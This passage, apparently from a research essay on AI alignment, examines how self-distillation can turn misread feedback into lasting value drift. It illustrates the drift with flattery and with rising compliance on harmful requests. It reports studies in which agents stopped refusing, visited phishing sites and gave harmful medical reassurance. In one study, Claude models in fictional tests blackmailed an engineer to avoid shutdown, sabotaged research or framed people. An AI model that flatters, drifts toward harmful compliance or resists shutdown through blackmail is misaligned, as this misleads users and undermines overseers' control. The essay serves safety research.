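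More computation can't replace an ability that the model lacks. Qwen3-1.7B had the same reference solutions and instructions as GPT-5.2, but located about a third as many of the wrong attempts. It could write a longer critique of Liam's statement without mentioning the negation. GPT-5.2's critique identified the negation and gave the small model an explanation that it had failed to produce itself. The gains in Kara and Ersoy's experiment depended on a much larger critic, so they do not show that the student could have improved as much by interpreting the reference solution alone.

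A stronger critic can have unhelpful habits too. Zuin and colleagues also tried GPT-5 mini as a critic for the base-9 problems, giving it the reference solutions and telling it to respect a task's conventions even when they were unusual. It still struggled to accept the arithmetic, and its reasoning became so long that the researchers abandoned the runs as too expensive.

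## How a misread correction could become a lasting value error: evidence from 2025 and 2026

When a self-teacher misreads a lesson in base 9, checking its sums against an answer key exposes the mistake. But a misread correction about values may lead to replies that people enjoy, so their later feedback may never expose it. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 each test only part of this process. An invented example shows how the whole process could work.

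### From "be kinder" to flattery

Suppose people show a model their plans. At first, 60% of its replies are blunt, 30% are kind and truthful, and 10% are flattering. Users keep answering "Be kinder." With this message in its prompt, the self-teacher multiplies the probabilities of the three kinds of reply by 1, 2 and 4, then rescales them to add up to 100%. This correctly makes blunt replies less likely, but it treats flattery as the kindest reply. In each round, the student learns to match the self-teacher exactly, and a moving teacher then copies the student's weights before the next round.

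| Moving teacher, with the misreading | Blunt | Kind and truthful | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After one round | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| After two rounds | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| After three rounds | 6% | 26% | 68% |

With a frozen teacher, flattery stops at 25% because the teacher applies its misreading to the same initial probabilities every time. A correct reading would quadruple only the probabilities of replies that are both kind and truthful. In that case, with a moving teacher, flattery would fall to 5.3%, then 1.8%, then 0.5%.

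A developer who measured only how kind the replies sounded could hardly tell the two readings apart. After three rounds, 94% of the replies would sound kind under the misreading and 97% under the right one.

Suppose users object to the flattery by writing "I wanted kindness, not flattery," and the model correctly makes flattery a quarter as likely relative to everything else. Three such objections would cut flattery from 68% of replies to 3%, and 77% would be kind and truthful, far more than at the start. Christiano's basin-of-attraction argument predicts this sort of recovery, in which the model makes up for misunderstanding the first request by understanding a later objection.

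But users have to object. Each misread request doubles the ratio of flattery to truthful kindness, and each correctly read objection divides it by four, so users would have to object once for every two such requests to keep the ratio constant. Those who enjoy the praise have no reason to object, and someone whose restaurant plan the model praised may not learn of its flaws until their savings are gone. As blunt replies disappeared, users would ask for kindness less often, which would slow the drift toward flattery but not reverse it.

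The model also has to interpret the objection correctly. If it interprets "not flattery" as "sound more sincere", it might double both kinds of warm reply, and flattery would rise slightly to 70%. The objection must also be used in training, which won't happen if the developer stops collecting feedback too early or lets a copy of the model select which messages to train on.

### Praise for refusing, followed by fewer refusals

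Real models can drift even when the feedback on their behavior is positive. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained two open models of 14 billion weights each, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, on 20 harmful requests that both had initially refused or answered safely. The self-teacher's prompt contained a short cue, which was "Excellent", "I like Owls" or, as a control, "Do not help with my request".

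In one version of the experiment, the student wrote the answers, and the cue came after them like a user's reply, as in SDPO. In the other, the self-teacher wrote the answers with the cue already in its prompt, and the student learned to predict those answers. After every update, the new model became the next self-teacher.

The main test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that did not overlap with the 20 used in training. A judge model decided whether each answer complied. Before training, Qwen3-14B complied with 31% of the requests and Phi-4 with 26%. When the self-teacher wrote the answers with "Excellent" in its prompt, compliance rose to 97% for Qwen3-14B after 120 updates (six passes through the 20 training requests) and to 94% for Phi-4 after 80 updates (four passes). When the student wrote the answers, "Excellent" raised compliance to between 47% and 57% on the two models,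 and "I like Owls" raised it to 73% on Qwen3-14B. With the control cue, the models stayed about as safe as before or became safer.

The trained models did as well as before on school maths and following precise instructions, so ordinary ability tests would not have revealed the change.

These figures are close to the worst case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discarded model versions that produced too much gibberish, then reported the training stage that scored as most harmful among the rest on a separate set of questions. The 97% also comes from the version in which "Excellent" appeared before any answer existed, so the word was not praise for anything. The smaller increases, from answers the student wrote, are better evidence about feedback.

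The researchers then replaced the fixed cue with simulated users, played by Qwen3-8B, in a set-up similar to that of Kleine Buening and colleagues. One user was an enthusiastic learner and the other valued practical answers. The researchers instructed both to accept refusals and never ask for more, and early in training the users thanked the model for its firmness. Qwen3-14B's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 55% when the student wrote the answers, and to as much as 64% when the self-teacher did.

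However, the simulated users also had instructions to give only positive feedback, so when the model began to comply, they praised that too. Real users and developers would sometimes object, and objections like these could rescue the process in the flattery example. The experiment shows what can happen without them, but not how much they would help.

Larger models drifted further when Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, using "Excellent" and answers written by the self-teacher. The smallest model became slightly safer, while the largest model's score rose by 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and by 65 on StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful an answer is. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more strongly to whatever is in their prompts. That ability also helps them learn from error messages in SDPO, so it could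 make self-distillation both more useful and more dangerous.

### Drift without a misreading

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the self-teacher's predictions and that repeated training amplifies the change. They compared the model at each stage of training with the original, token by token, and found that the difference grew over time and was largest in the first few tokens of an answer. Those tokens matter because earlier research had found that safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. A model that starts its answer without the usual refusal often goes on to help.

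A tiny change could grow over repeated rounds. As an invented example, suppose a model opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time, and the cue makes every other opening 1.5 times as likely relative to refusing. After one round, the other openings have a combined probability of 0.15%, too little for most tests to detect. With a moving teacher, that probability reaches about 60% after 18 rounds, whereas with a frozen teacher it would stay at 0.15%. The control cue makes refusing more likely, so more rounds would only strengthen the refusals.

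This explanation is incomplete. When the researchers added "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the original models' prompts, compliance stayed the same or fell, so amplifying that effect should have made the models safer. The push towards compliance may have been too small to show up in sampled answers, or its direction may have changed as the weights changed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call their account a hypothesis, and they don't know which properties of a cue cause the problem.

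The result shows a model moving away from anything its feedback could reasonably mean, since someone who writes "Excellent" after a refusal isn't asking for fewer refusals. But it doesn't show that the model misunderstood the praise. No one asked the models how they interpreted it, and "I like Owls" is unrelated to the request, so there is little in it to misread. A model might explain the praise correctly when asked and still drift, because self-distillation trains on every change a message causes in the model's predictions, whether or not that change is related to the message's meaning.

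The flattery example and this experiment therefore involve different dangers. A better understanding of "be kinder" would prevent the flattery, but it might not prevent drift caused by side effects of the prompt. In the programming experiments, a student that surpassed its initial self-teacher had improved. Here the student also ended up far from its initial self-teacher, but in an unwanted direction, even though that teacher was at least as safe as the original model.

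### When agents learn from their own experience

Models can also lose caution when their training includes no feedback about safety. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested several systems that improve themselves. In one of them, Absolute-Zero, a model invents programming tasks and learns by solving them. Every model they tested that had trained on this kind of self-generated data became less safe. When they retrained two of the models and checked them every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually, with no sudden collapse. A computer-use agent trained on tasks it had failed stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

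These models were learning to solve tasks, so the simplest explanation is that they forgot some of their earlier caution. Forgetting is a different cause from a misread correction, but a developer who tested only for ability would see similar results.

A model can lose caution even if its weights never change. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B repair software for three rounds and write down the strategies that had worked. With these notes in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate for risky code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Deleting the notes should undo this kind of change. Self-distillation would make the change much harder to undo, because it moves the effect of a prompt into the weights.

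Another of their experiments comes closer to a misreading. They gave models records of past actions and the feedback each had received, in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In a typical case, customers had given high ratings after getting refunds, and the agent then offered a refund to someone who had not asked for one. A medical agent with a record of successful reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback in more than 60% of cases, although this went against the interests of the user or the business.

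In the early theory's terms, these agents had a feedback model in which a high rating meant the action was good in general, when the rating only showed that the customer liked the refund. The researchers wrote the histories to invite this mistake, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often it happens in practice, but it does show that capable models were prone to it in 2025.

### Written rules with more than one reading

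Developers could try to prevent misreadings by writing down what they want. Constitutional AI started with 16 short principles in 2022. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is much longer and describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude. It is the final authority for Claude's training. A model still has to interpret such a text before using it to critique or revise an answer.

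*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 applied Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm, while operating an imaginary lift in a city locked down because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to protect them. Although neither the rule nor the couple's wish had changed, GPT-4 let them out after hearing that some time had passed, because it now judged that confinement was doing more harm than good.

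To measure such differences, He and colleagues took 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and asked five open models whether replies from real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

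A single dissenting model counted as disagreement, so the figures make the models look more divided than a majority vote would. Some of the disagreement is probably about when the rule applies. Most conversations have nothing to do with humanity's benefit, and a model has to decide whether a recipe that doesn't mention that benefit breaks the rule. The same uncertainty causes models to overgeneralise when a user doesn't specify where a correction applies.

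In *CAPE*, Ball (2025) reports that models agreed on 67% of critiques based on written principles, compared with 99.7% when a program checked exact requirements. The 67% figure depends heavily on what counts as agreement between two critiques, and Ball was promoting the program-based checks. Still, the comparison makes sense, since a program applies a rule the same way every time. Ball also had five people judge 500 answers. They agreed only moderately on whether medical advice was good, and much more on whether it recommended only approved drugs and mentioned the reasons not to take them. The second question is easier to agree on because it covers less, so advice can meet those requirements and still be bad for the patient.

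He and colleagues tried two ways of reducing disagreement. One was to tell the five models how to read a rule, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose, using 12 strategies adapted from those that judges use. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no strategy. Many strategies helped with a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

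They also had a small model rewrite five rules to make one judge model's verdicts more consistent across the 12 strategies. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the verdicts match. For "minimize overall threats to humanity", average entropy fell from 0.413, the value when one of twelve verdicts differs, to 0.033. It also fell sharply for the other four rules.

Part of this success came from weaker rules. The original rule on torture and slavery told the model to "discourage and oppose" them, and the rewritten one told it not to "promote or condone" them. A pasta recipe clearly satisfies the new rule but arguably not the old one, and a rule that almost every reply satisfies is easy to agree on. Even so, most of the seven people who compared the selected versions saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may still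 differ from what a rule's author intended.

Agreement between models can also come from a shared bias. On average, all five models leaned towards broad readings, though not for every rule. If the author meant a rule narrowly, adding more judges with this bias would make the wrong reading look better supported. Similarly, several models might agree that "be kinder" calls for more reassurance.

An instruction can leave conflicts unresolved even when every reader understands its words. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that "Be helpful and harmless" does not determine which aim should prevail when the two conflict, and that a fixed set of values can become outdated as AI changes the world. For example, a developer might equate transparency with clear explanations, then build a model whose clear explanations are unrelated to how it reached its answers. The original instruction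 would not distinguish these explanations from ones that describe how the model reached its answers.

This argument is philosophical, not experimental. Spizzirri proposes continually revising the specification, but in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, the moving teacher's constant revision of its reading allowed the models to drift. Revision helps only if something outside the loop can show that the new reading is better.

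### Training that carries over to new situations

Persistence makes a misreading dangerous, but it could also preserve a good reading. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where misconduct would help the model reach its goal. The model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose such misconduct in 22% of cases.

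The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which a model had behaved well, which lowered the misconduct rate only to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. These answers discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, and the rate fell to about 3%.

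This second method is essentially context distillation, so it is evidence that distilling a prompt can improve safety as well as damage it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention other examples: Anthropic researchers distilled a prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless in 2021, and Meta used context distillation in the safety training of Llama 2. Kutasov and colleagues may have got the opposite result to the experiments with "Excellent" because their instructions described the desired behaviour and a separate judge removed bad answers before training.

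Another dataset consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, so the model never had to resist temptation itself. Training on about 3 million tokens of this data reduced misconduct to about 1%, while the same result took about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The advice data also improved the model's results on a broader automated audit more than either set of test-like dilemmas did.

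The most important step in preparing the advice was the last, in which Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote its answer to fit. Without this step, the trained model's misconduct rate was 19%. Claude therefore applied the constitution much better when it compared an existing answer with it than when it wrote the first version. This resembles the models that learned more from a reference solution after they had written a critique.

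Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than showing examples of it. This is plausible for corrections too. A gentle and honest reply to the person with the restaurant plan doesn't show which of its features the user wanted. Explaining that people take bad news better when it comes gently, but still need to hear it, rules out flattery. The experiments don't completely isolate the effect of reasons, since the better answers may have differed in other ways.

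Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the trained models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, so they had not fully adopted the values they could describe.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, is less encouraging. Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the Anthropic interpretability team's summary of its experience, not a measured rate, but it covers newer models.

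The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of the obvious training methods generalised poorly, and that success depended on choosing the data carefully. If a misread correction generalises narrowly, flattery learned from talk about restaurants might not spread to medical questions, but a later correction about flattery in one setting might not spread either.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

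An audit can catch a misreading only if it measures something that training did not directly improve. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on dilemmas close to the test reduced misconduct on the test but not on separate automated audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and the model's blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with broader methods.

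The distinction has become more important as AI automates this work. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* reported that Claude had trained models to improve on public tests for all ten kinds of alignment failure it worked on, including privacy violations, without reducing the models' abilities. Such improvements are useful, but Kutasov and colleagues' results show that a better score on a chosen test doesn't establish that the underlying problem has gone.

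Audits work best when developers repeat them during training. In the experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues, the drift built up over many updates, so a safety test at each stage could have caught it early. An audit for flattery would need questions on which the pleasing answer is false. Reading the model's written reasoning may help less than it used to. Lindsey notes that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, and the interpretability team is working on ways to inspect their internal activity instead.

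When Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated one of their most harmful set-ups, with "Excellent" and answers written by the self-teacher, but froze the self-teacher at its initial weights, compliance with harmful requests did not rise. This is strong evidence that changes in the self-teacher's weights caused the drift in that setting, though they did not report the same test for answers written by the student.

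A frozen teacher keeps its initial misreadings. In the base-9 experiments, a frozen self-teacher kept reading the solutions in base 10, while a moving one learned the new convention. In the flattery example, a frozen teacher stops the error from growing but never removes it. A teacher that moves a small part of the way toward the student at each update worked well in SDPO. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested only a frozen teacher and one that copied every change in the student, which was the least stable choice in the SDPO experiments, so how much safety a slow-moving teacher preserves is an open question.

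Mixing harmless requests into risky training data is a common precaution, but it did not reliably protect the models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the number of training requests at 20 but replaced some of the harmful ones with harmless questions, such as how many days a leap year has. The figures are the share of SORRY-Bench requests the models complied with after training with "Excellent".

| Harmful share of training requests | Qwen3-14B, self-teacher writes | Qwen3-14B, student writes | Phi-4, self-teacher writes | Phi-4, student writes |
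|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.1% | 31.1% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| 75% | 88.3% | 48.6% | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| 50% | 83.6% | 48.1% | 93.5% | 98.3% |
| 25% | 71.7% | 14.0% | 89.6% | 74.9% |

Only one of the twelve mixtures left a model safer than before. Each result comes from a single trained model, and the training settings varied between mixtures, so small differences in the table mean little. In early trials, randomly chosen harmless requests used alone caused no such drift, although some specially selected ones did.

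An outside critic can supply an interpretation that the model lacks, as GPT-5.2 did when it explained a small model's errors in logic puzzles. For values, the results depend on what the critic is allowed to do and what standard it uses. A separate model with frozen weights played the simulated users who praised Qwen3-14B, but they gave no protection because their instructions ruled out criticism. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used to score answers. This worked less well than using a judge that looked specifically for misconduct, apparently because the preference model was as uncertain as Claude about how to behave in such dilemmas.

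A model can sometimes criticise itself usefully when given the standard to apply. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model rate each of its answers from 1 to 5 on a list of principles, then critique and revise the answer if any rating is below 3. With models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, this reduced serious violations of the principles, and fine-tuning on the revisions built the improvement into the model. The method relies on models being better at noticing a violation than at avoiding one. It doesn't protect against a principle that the model consistently misreads, because the same misreading guides the rating, the critique and the revision.

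A model told to "Be kinder" could ask whether the user wants a gentler tone or a more favourable opinion of the plan, and one reply would settle the ambiguity. One of the example principles that Bell and colleagues give their models is to ask clarifying questions when an answer depends on missing context. But they measured how well answers followed the principles, not whether asking questions would prevent a misreading from entering the weights. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models could not ask their simulated users questions.

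A model will ask for clarification only if it detects that a request is ambiguous. One that confidently treats flattery as the kindest reply would not ask, and Dai raised the same objection to overseers who read too literally. To avoid relying on the model's doubts, a developer could require a question whenever several readings of a correction would lead to different training updates. Someone would still have to list those readings, and a model given that task would omit flattery if it did not identify it as a possible misreading.
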